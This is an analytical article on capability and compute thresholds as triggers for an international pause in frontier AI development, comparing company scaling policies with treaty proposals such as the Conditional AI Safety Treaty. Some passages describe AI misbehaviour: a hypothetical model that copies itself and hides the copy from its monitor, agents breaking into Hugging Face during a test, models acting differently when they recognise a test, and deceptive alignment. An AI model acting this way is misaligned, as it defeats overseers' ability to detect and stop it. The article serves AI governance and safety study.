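# Capability thresholds as triggers for an international pause in AI development

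## From company thresholds to an international trigger

A capability threshold is a specified level of AI capability that triggers an agreed response. Since 2023, most leading AI companies have published policies that call for adding safeguards or stopping if a model reaches such a threshold. Some researchers and campaigners want states to take the same approach. Governments would agree on a threshold in advance and, once a model reached it, jointly halt work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time.

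A trigger is the condition that obliges the parties to halt. A conditional pause begins when a trigger is met and ends when developers meet stated safety conditions. An unconditional pause begins at once or on a set date, regardless of what tests of current models show. Supporters of the two disagree about when to halt, but they fear much the same things, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

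### Thresholds, tests and safety cases

A company sets its thresholds in its scaling policy, a published document that ties levels of model capability to safeguards or to a halt. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is a typical capability threshold, which a model reaches when it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published scaling policies by December 2025, up from three in August 2024. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

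A compute threshold is a cruder measure. It is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which rules apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as one with systemic risk. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and compute runs on physical chips that an outsider can count, so most treaty proposals start with compute. But better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play but widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

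Determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The UK's AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has sketched one for offensive cyber capabilities with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The choice between evaluations and safety cases matters most when the risk is uncertain, because development would continue if a halt required a positive test result but would pause if continuing required a safety case.

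### How a scaling policy works

The standard definition is in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. Under this definition, a developer's policy should specify what level of capability the developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or scaling up their capabilities until those measures improve.

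METR gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the protocols for making a bioweapon. Its developer would need safeguards that prevent users, including the company's own staff, from getting that help, and security good enough to prevent any malicious actor from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Without the safeguards, the developer must not deploy the model, even internally. If security is inadequate, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until security catches up. The developer may continue if both protections are in place, so reaching a threshold does not by itself force a halt. It has to halt when the model's capabilities exceed what it can protect against. For the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research itself, METR thought that adequate protection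 might need advances in basic science, and that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

Training can continue while tests are being run, so a developer also has to avoid overshooting the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the compute a model would have needed without improvements in technique) and at least every three months. As a buffer, it aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the level of concern. If that level were 600 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that fell just short at 99 units would be tested again by 396, still below 600. This approach assumes that someone can measure the distance to the danger. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold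 buffer, because it could not predict such a gap with confidence using its methods. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

METR argued that a policy of this kind should appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the evaluations are accurate enough, a condition METR emphasized, development stops only where dangerous capabilities appear. The claim that a trigger can unite the two sides comes from this argument.

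METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks, and described scaling policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, not as a substitute for regulation. It revised that paragraph on 26 October 2023, after some readers worried that the text would seem to recommend conditional pauses over an immediate one, even if the immediate one could be achieved globally and reliably. METR wanted to avoid that reading, and added that views on pausing varied among its staff.

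The policies could also make matters worse if cautious developers slowed down and reckless ones did not. METR therefore proposed an escape clause. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing it, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This is the limit of what one company can promise. For later enforcement, METR mentioned treaties and conditional sanctions.

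### The five parts of a trigger

An agreement to stop when a condition is met must specify which indicator to measure, which body judges it, what action it triggers, which parties are bound, and what allows them to resume. The table lists these five parts for Anthropic's 2023 policy and for the treaty recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). That treaty is a more detailed version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, first proposed in November 2024.

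| Part | Company policy (Anthropic, 2023) | Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations | A compute threshold as a filter, then audits of each model above it |
| Judge | The company's own staff, who report to its board | A network of AISIs |
| Action | The company pauses training of the model | States ensure that the model's developer pauses |
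| Parties | One company | States, including at least the United States and China |
| Resuming | The next level of safeguards is defined and its security measures are in place, or analysis shows the test was too cautious | No separate test; the AISIs must be convinced that the risk is acceptable |

The largest change is in who must comply. METR's checklist for a good scaling policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability, but not who is bound, because a company's policy applies only to that company. If Anthropic pauses alone, it bears the losses while its competitors keep training. Under the treaty, every developer in the member states would face the same audits, ideally including those working for governments and armed forces.

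An international trigger would also change who judges the test results. Under the 2023 policy, if a test indicated danger, Anthropic's staff would pause training and work out whether the warning was correct. If they found the test too cautious, they could write a new one and continue once the board had approved the change. That may be reasonable, but the organisation deciding is the one that wants the model. Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to public bodies with access to a model's inner workings. This creates a problem that a company does not have, because a public body may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Each government would therefore have to accept findings about foreign models that it could not reproduce.

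The condition for resuming is easy to neglect, but it largely determines how long a pause lasts. Anthropic knew roughly what it would have to do to restart, which was to define the next safety level and build the security that went with it. A developer under the treaty would have to persuade someone else, perhaps with a safety case, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take. If the standard of proof were high enough, a conditional pause could last as long as any moratorium.

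### From the open letter to Seoul

The demand for a pause came before the scaling policies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols under outside audit.

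The letter covers the parties well but the other four parts poorly. It sets a ceiling, GPT-4, but doesn't specify who would judge whether a new system exceeds it, and its condition for resuming is mostly a length of time. It has no trigger because the signatories held that the time to stop had already come. No such pause followed. Under the first scaling policies, which appeared that September, development would instead continue until evidence gave a reason to stop.

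*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in its final form in *Science* on 20 May 2024, then extended the idea to government. It proposed policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements if AI advances quickly and looser ones if it slows. Such a rule is attractive because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on it. Yoshua Bengio had signed the open letter, and four of his 24 co-authors worked at Chinese universities.

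"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is often cited for its if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance to take a named action if a named condition is met. The paper asks for these commitments only from major AI companies, which would promise specific safety measures if they found red-line capabilities in their systems, as a bridge until regulation was complete. It lists the power to halt development separately, among the measures governments must be ready to take with exceptionally capable systems, alongside licensing and strict security requirements. A halt would last until adequate protections were ready. The paper also calls for international governance that would enforce standards against recklessness and misuse, and for national institutions able to facilitate international agreements and partnerships. A joint halt by several states would combine these elements,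 but the paper does not propose one. It also warns that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions that rest on red lines need large safety margins.

On 21 May 2024, the day after the paper came out, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. Each company also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

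That is a promise to halt, and a Chinese company made it too. But the thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company confident in its safeguards can pass any level of capability without breaching them. Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and the commitments are voluntary. They do say that the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the companies' home governments are party, so if states ever agree on a trigger, the signatories have already said they should follow it.

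States took a first step a day later, when 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. They named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the evasion of human oversight. The United States signed, while China took part in the discussions but is not on the list of signatories. The statement did not oblige anyone to stop at a threshold. Specialists have also come closer to agreeing on the indicator than on the action. Experts in the 2025 survey could not agree on what companies should do after a breach.

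Miotti and Wasil had already argued in *Taking control* (2023), written for the UK's first AI summit that autumn, that "responsible scaling" and other voluntary commitments would let companies go on racing, and that governments should demand affirmative evidence of safety from developers of advanced AI. METR agreed that voluntary commitments would not be enough, but the two sides disagreed over whether development should stop only after a test found danger. Under an international trigger, development would still continue until a test found danger, but the halt would then apply to all companies instead of one. Supporters and critics disagree over whether a shared trigger would reconcile scaling policies with the demand for a pause or postpone the pause until it could no longer work.

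## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and how it would work

The most explicit proposal for a shared trigger is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in the Netherlands, proposed it in TIME in November 2024. In March 2025 he, Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin published a paper with detailed provisions. Both versions call for governments to halt AI development that has become too dangerous, but they define the danger differently and would not stop the same activities.

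### The 2024 article

Under the treaty described in the article, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to loss of control. Barten expected that the most powerful states, once they had signed, would want to verify each other's compliance and prevent anyone from building uncontrollable AI elsewhere.

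He did not define "too close" but proposed that the AISIs decide, because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private developers. He thought the question would remain difficult but that someone would have to answer it.

Making the pause conditional was a concession by Barten, who had argued for an outright pause in the same magazine in July 2023. By late 2024 he accepted that many people found a global pause politically unpalatable, since artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning machines with human-like cognition) might still be a long way off and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. But he thought it risky to delay the agreement. Another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models, might lead to AGI within a few months of training, which would be too little time to negotiate a treaty. He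 therefore proposed that countries agree to the pause in advance and halt development only once the treaty's condition was met.

Barten discussed timing again in May 2025, in the South China Morning Post article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*. Some company heads and academics expected AGI within two or three years, while sceptics thought it could take a decade. He argued that a conditional treaty would suit either forecast because it would restrict nothing until a serious threat was close. It would also remove each country's fear that regulating alone would give the other an advantage.

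Much AI development would stay legal under the treaty. Barten wrote that all AI at the time was "far below" the level of loss of control and so would be unaffected, as would future systems built for a single task such as climate modelling. Developers could also build more general systems if they demonstrated to a regulator that the model's risk of loss of control was below a limit such as 0.002% per year. This test of a particular model is separate from the AISIs' judgement of how close AI in general had come to loss of control, and Barten did not explain how the two fit together. The most natural reading is that after the trigger, training stops except where a developer can meet the limit.

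### The 2025 paper

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding when AI development must pause. Under their treaty, AI safety institutes (AISIs) set a compute threshold, and every model above it comes under oversight. AISIs or other public bodies test these models during training, at intervals the AISIs approve. If the AISIs find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must ensure that its development pauses.

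A developer that crosses the compute threshold must submit to audits but can continue training as long as the AISIs remain satisfied. Their judgment that the risk is unacceptable triggers the pause. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten (2025) described his earlier article as also proposing a pause when the AISIs determine that AI's risks have become unacceptable, so he apparently regarded the two as one proposal. But they differ in substance, because the article's trigger is a capability, or at least nearness to one. A judgment of risk also depends on safeguards and security, so the AISIs could reach different conclusions about two equally capable models.

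The paper's trigger also covers more kinds of harm than the article, which is about loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues add other malfunctions and malicious use, so a model that nobody expects to escape human control could still lead to a pause if it would help someone build a biological weapon.

The halt, however, is narrower in the paper. In the article, states stop any potentially unsafe training, which could mean every frontier project in the country. In the paper, they pause only the model that failed its audit, so a competitor with a weaker model could keep training until its own audit went badly. If the AISIs applied the same standard to everyone, developers would stop at about the same level of danger, but the leader would stop first and the others could catch up. That may make the treaty easier to accept for a country that is behind and harder for the one that is ahead.

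The treaty would supplement model tests with security and governance audits. Security audits would check whether attackers could steal the weights or the source code. Governance audits would examine the developer's risk management and its safety culture, meaning whether it really gives safety priority. The concept of safety culture comes from the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it by reviewing documents and interviewing staff. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that accredited private firms could do both kinds of audit, while public bodies would carry out the evaluations that need deep access to a model.

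Cloud companies, which rent developers the chips they train on, would have to identify their customers, much as banks do, and report how much compute each one uses. Inspectors could make routine visits to sites, or short-notice visits when a violation was suspected, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments would also track chips and look for undeclared data centres.

The treaty does not exempt an international research laboratory, though several earlier proposals would have let such a laboratory build AI systems that companies were barred from building.

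### One model's path from first report to pause

The following example uses the paper's steps, but its numbers and test results are invented. Suppose the AISIs have set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and an American company plans to train a model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The company rents its chips from a cloud provider, which checks the customer's identity and reports the compute to a designated authority. The authorities learn of the model through this report. The paper does not propose requiring developers to register planned training runs, so if the company owned its data centre, the authorities would have to learn of the run from chip sales, energy use or an inspection. A real treaty would probably add that requirement.

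Auditors then visit the company to check whether an intruder could copy the weights and whether staff who raise safety problems are listened to. Meanwhile, the US institute approves a testing schedule, with one round at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and another after each additional 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The institute's staff have white-box access, meaning they can examine the model's weights and internal activity and train it further to see what it can do.

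The first round finds nothing alarming. In the second, the model copies itself to another machine inside the test environment and hides the copy from the software that monitors it. The institute must decide whether the risk is unacceptable before anyone is obliged to pause, so it asks the company for a safety case. The company argues that its real monitoring system is better than the one in the test and would catch any such attempt. The institute tests that system, finds that it misses one attempt in five, and concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

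The US government now has a duty to act and could order the cloud provider to cut off access to the chips. Training stops at 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, halfway through. The Chinese institute receives the results but cannot repeat the most sensitive tests itself, and China may want an inspector to confirm that the chips are not being used for the same model under another name.

The company still has its half-trained model after a pause. The provision covers development, and Scholefield and colleagues do not say whether a developer may keep using a paused model internally, for instance to write code for the next one. Stopping training does not remove the danger if the danger comes from the model's own actions.

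### The 0.002% limit

Barten described a risk of 0.002% per year, or one in 50,000, as the safety threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors, without giving a source. His later paper with Scholefield and colleagues cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that core damage should occur less than 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> times per year, which is 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years. Barten's limit is five times stricter than that goal.

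The two figures also measure different events. Core damage means the reactor's fuel has overheated and begun to fail, though the containment building may still keep the radioactivity in. According to Barten, loss of control could end in human extinction. If society tolerates less risk for greater harms, a limit near the reactor goal looks lenient. The limit also applies to each model separately. Twenty models that each just met it would together carry a risk of about 0.04% per year, or roughly 2% over fifty years, assuming their risks were independent.

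It is hard to see how a developer could prove that it meets such a limit. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a yearly risk is below 0.002% would take about 150,000 model-years without a loss of control. Nuclear engineers cannot wait that long either, so they estimate how often each component fails and multiply along the sequences that lead to an accident. If the main cooling fails once in 100 years and the backup fails one time in 100 when needed, the core is at risk once in 10,000 years, which is the US goal.

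That method depends on measured failure rates and reasonably independent failures, and developers of frontier models have neither. A model that can get past one safeguard may get past the next for the same reason, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

A developer could instead argue that its model lacks the abilities it would need to escape control. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers expect early safety cases to rest on this kind of evidence, with mathematical models or formal proofs coming later. But this argument requires extremely reliable tests. If there is a 1% chance that the testers missed a dangerous ability, and a 1% chance per year that a model with that ability would cause a loss of control, the combined risk is 0.01% per year, five times the limit of 0.002%. To meet the limit, the testers would have to be 99.8% sure that they had missed nothing.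 The UK's AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Expert forecasts of AI risk vary too widely to settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a group of experts saw a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). *Priority AI risks* (2026), a summary by one of the study's co-authors, reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Geoffrey Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important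 Questions* (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving also wrote the UK AISI's 2024 post on safety cases, the kind of document that would have to prove the 0.002% figure.

These forecasts concern different outcomes and periods, and none of them is about a single model. Even the low forecast of 2% by 2050 averages about 0.08% per year, some forty times what Barten would allow one model. That forecast covers all AI systems and every kind of AI catastrophe, so an individual model might still fall within the limit. But experts who differ this much about the total risk are unlikely to agree on one model's share to a thousandth of a percentage point. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

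If regulators enforced the limit literally, they would probably have to refuse every general model near the trigger, so for now no developer could use the exception for those who can prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues were more cautious. Their treaty would let the AISIs ask for safety cases showing that risk stays below "quantified levels", but Scholefield and colleagues do not specify those levels, and they mention the reactor goal only as an example from another industry.

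### Where other proposals draw the line

Scholefield and colleagues did not choose a number for their compute threshold either, but they reviewed several earlier plans that did. These were Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty to prohibit dangerous AI, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify whether states enforce common standards, and a plan for a global pause from the campaign group PauseAI. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues defined levels of risk in words instead of compute figures.

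The table separates triggers from standing caps, which apply from the day the treaty takes effect, whatever tests show.

| Proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Regulation begins; above 10<sup>24</sup>, only a multinational consortium may develop models | Standing oversight, then a standing cap |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models; above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nobody may | Standing caps |
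| Trager and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developers need a licence | Standing oversight |
| PauseAI | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, along with model size and expected capabilities | Developers may continue only if evaluations allow it | Standing cap with exceptions |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Tolerable" risk, then "unacceptable" risk | Above the lower level, only an international laboratory may develop models; above the higher, nobody may until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist | Triggers |
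| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute level that the AISIs set | Audits, and a pause if the AISIs find unacceptable risk | Filter, then a trigger |

The compute figures span a factor of 10,000, from Miotti and Wasil's 10<sup>21</sup> to PauseAI's 10<sup>25</sup>. Most are also lower than the thresholds in national rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed used the same threshold. These thresholds may be higher partly because the rules required less of companies. A government can require reports from a handful of companies without much controversy, while several of the treaties would stop companies from building certain models at all.

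With a standing cap, nobody has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Bilge's upper limit would stop a harmless model of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and permit a dangerous one of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but developers and foreign inspectors would know in advance whether a model exceeded it. The proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues comes closest to a trigger in the full sense, since its ban begins at a level of risk and ends when control mechanisms exist. But its threshold is vague, because two governments could disagree about whether the same model's risk was tolerable.

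Any compute figure also needs regular revision as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their cap, and other researchers think every couple of months would be better. Revising a cap is political because it changes who may build what. Scholefield and colleagues would let the AISIs revise the filter and decide how to count compute, including whether to count what developers use after the main training run. Since lowering the filter leads to more audits, not an automatic halt, governments may be more willing to leave that decision to technical staff.

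### What the provisions leave open

Scholefield and colleagues expect the AISIs to recognize each other's findings but provide no rule for when they disagree, such as when the US institute clears an American model and the Chinese institute, reading the same results, does not. If any one institute could force a pause, each government could halt its rival's best model. If the home institute made the final decision, each country would judge its own companies. Under a majority vote, smaller members could stop an American or Chinese project that both of those governments wanted to continue. The United States and China would want to know which rule applied before signing.

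The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In one sentence of the paper, the AISIs "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next, states pause development if the AISIs determine that it does. A model whose risk nobody can establish would fail the first standard without triggering a pause under the second. Many frontier models could fall into this gap, because a figure like 0.002% is so hard to prove. The treaty's wording can support either of two views covered in the paper's review. Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer, while the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene, such as a controlled trial in which non-experts try to make a bioweapon.

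The paper's abstract gives the network of AISIs "authority to pause development", but under the provisions, states bear the ultimate responsibility for enforcement. The paper does not settle whether a government could decline to act if it thought its own institute had made a mistake.

The provisions give developers no way to appeal a finding, set no deadline for the AISIs to respond to a dispute, and include no procedure for resuming development. Scholefield and colleagues do not say whether the institute that ordered the pause would also review the developer's case for lifting it, or whether the pause would cover a smaller model the company trained on the same data in the meantime.

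States could settle some of this after signing. In a framework convention, the form that governments used for climate change, parties first accept general duties and then negotiate detailed protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, two legal scholars whose work the paper reviews, recommend that form for AI and advise listing the protocols and their timetables at the start. The drawback for a trigger is that a model could reach the dangerous level before the parties had agreed on how to vote.

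### Has AI reached the trigger?

Two years ago, Barten said that all AI was "far below" the level of loss of control, but he cited no test for this. The Observatory does not appear to have declared since then that AI has reached the trigger, and its publications suggest that it does not know where the trigger is.

In January 2026 the Observatory and PauseAI launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmark scores for nine dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-proliferation, and relates them to four scenarios in which AI takes over. The site's *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AI systems have the capabilities listed for it. But in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, 2026), the two organizations admitted that they did not know exactly where the red lines were, and that even if they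 did, they could not always measure them reliably.

One of their scales changed within a week. It uses METR's measure of the longest task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete half the time. The site had set 100% at eight hours. A commenter familiar with METR's position objected that METR did not consider eight hours enough autonomy for a takeover and that its working lower bound was 40 hours, but later called that figure an initial guess at a warning threshold. By 29 January the site had moved the 100% mark to 40 hours, so a model that had scored 100% would now score 20%.

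Events have also made "far below" less certain. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls the incident an early example of significant capabilities and loss of control multiplying each other's risk. The agents were far from being a system that nobody can ever stop, and an AISI might reasonably conclude that the trigger had not been met. But under the paper's broader wording, the AISI would at least have had to consider whether the risk was unacceptable.

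Barten no longer seems much attached to the condition. His organisation has moved on to threat models and enforcement, and *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers the latter. In forum comments in 2026, Barten wrote that the organisation had "campaigned a bit" for a conditional treaty but would happily sign up for an unconditional pause, and that he saw no appetite for either. He also thought that the people working on evaluations should have worked on something else, because regulation lacked public awareness and political support, not better tests.

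## The case that scaling policies and pause demands can converge

The people who thought a trigger could build support for a pause mostly made their case in September and October 2023, just after Anthropic published the first scaling policy, and several of them worked at AI companies or had close ties to them. They argued that a good scaling policy is already a conditional pause, so campaigners should work on its conditions and governments should enforce them.

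### Hubinger's plan

The most direct statement of this view is Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger disclosed at the start that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and he advised writing that condition into a scaling policy. He welcomed the pause campaigns because they built public support for regulation, but he thought companies and governments did not know how to respond because the campaigners weren't asking for a particular policy. A scaling policy, by contrast, specifies when to stop and when to resume.

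Hubinger's plan distinguishes two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to other computers, while a safety evaluation measures whether it would try. He thought that careful engineers could already test capabilities reliably, but that nobody yet knew how to test what a model would try to do. Capability tests are enough while models are too weak to take over. For models that might be strong enough, he wanted scaling policies to leave an explicit gap for the safety test. Researchers would fill it later with tests based on an understanding of how the model works inside.

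Hubinger described one way things could go well, without forecasting that it would happen. Companies would first adopt scaling policies voluntarily, and governments would then base binding rules on them. By the time a model might be capable of a takeover, researchers would know what evidence could rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Governments would require that evidence, and a developer that could not supply it would have to stop scaling and put its resources into interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, until it could.

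He expected governments to follow the companies because an industry is easy to regulate when most firms have accepted a standard and a few are moving ahead without it. METR argued, more practically, that regulators could learn from the companies' procedures and hire the people who had run them.

The voluntary part of Hubinger's plan has gone roughly as he hoped, but the binding part has not. Anthropic was the only company with a scaling policy when he wrote, and most of its main rivals have since published their own. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the most promising regulation requires companies to have something like a scaling policy, but that no government had come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions. He had found that policymakers cared enormously about whether a safety practice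 would slow the industry down, and were much readier to require what companies already did. This is awkward for Hubinger's plan, because a halt is the part of a scaling policy that companies have practised least.

In early 2025, a reader reviewing Hubinger's post concluded that policies enforced through regulation, perhaps international, could roughly be "pauses done right", but that voluntary policies were not. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the start. The two therefore agreed about what was needed, but the reviewer doubted it would happen soon.

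Some supporters of a pause also rejected the demand for a resumption condition. They wanted development to resume when scientists understood how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, but they thought nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. If governments insisted on one, developers might learn to pass it without making their AI any safer. Hubinger's empty slot for future safety tests partly meets this objection, since the developer must wait until a good test exists. But someone would still have to decide when a test was good enough.

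### Five reasons to wait for a trigger

*Aim For Conditional AI Pauses*, a post by an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, compared conditional and unconditional pauses in more detail. It was part of the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of essays published that September on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) grouped the post with proposals for a "surgical pause", which developers save for when it would do the most good.

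The researcher preferred a conditional pause to a temporary ban on models above a compute threshold, with moderate to high confidence. The researcher thought a permanent worldwide pause might be even better, since a world able to agree on one could probably solve many other problems too, but set that option aside as unrealistic.

The post gives a sample trigger based on METR's work on autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself without human help. A developer would have to pause once its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. The developer could continue only after showing that the associated risks would not arise.

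This trigger has a margin of safety. Suppose replication takes ten steps. A model that can do only eight of them cannot replicate on its own. Even a model that could do each step with 80% reliability would complete all ten only about 11% of the time if its failures were independent. The margin is smaller if a person helps with the missing steps or if the model can try again.

The trigger could also go off too early. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the five best models performed in late 2025 on a test of the skills needed for replication. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world. METR raised the same problem in 2023, writing that nobody could be sure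 of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Hubinger thought it hardly mattered which dangerous capability was tested, because most of them should be highly correlated. That may be true of models trained without the test in mind. But a developer facing a halt has a reason to suppress the ability that the regulator measures, and the others could then keep growing unnoticed.

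The researcher gave five reasons to wait for a trigger like this, including that a later pause would leave safety researchers with more powerful models to study. Supporters of conditional pauses disagree about how valuable this is. Karnofsky thought that by October 2023 researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had. Stronger models are useful to study only if they are still safe to keep and run, so this benefit depends on the trigger being met before models become too dangerous for that.

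The researcher also expected a later pause to suffer less from overhang, the build-up of chips and better methods that could make AI leap ahead once a pause ends, partly because progress would have slowed by then. It has not. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

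A second reason was that people would become more willing to pause as evidence of danger grew, so a later pause would probably last longer. The researcher was very uncertain about this, but the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gives it some support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually a leading advocate of fast AI development, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed a statement asking the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. But the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

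Those people were reacting to a real break-in, and test results may be less persuasive. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this situation a "grey zone", and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act.

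Waiting for a longer pause is also risky. Suppose that an immediate pause would last six months and a pause after clear evidence would last two years. Waiting produces a longer pause on average only if the trigger has more than a one in four chance of working before the danger arrives, and that calculation leaves out the harm done if the trigger fails.

The researcher's third reason was that deploying stronger models would give companies and governments practice in handling misuse and disruption, because they could observe these problems instead of speculating about them. They can learn this way from any failure small enough to recover from, and there have been many. This practice would help less with a danger that appears only in very advanced systems, and Karnofsky considers such a danger a real possibility.

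The fourth reason was wider support. Most people can accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, and the researcher expected opposition to fall as the condition became less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. The fifth was that nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Hubinger likewise wrote that companies and governments are much more willing to sacrifice value they might gain in the future than value they already have.

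The benefits of stronger research models, greater will to pause and practice at deployment all depend on warning signs appearing in time. A treaty could have wide support and a light initial burden from the day governments signed it, even if its trigger later proved useless, so its popularity is poor evidence that it would work.

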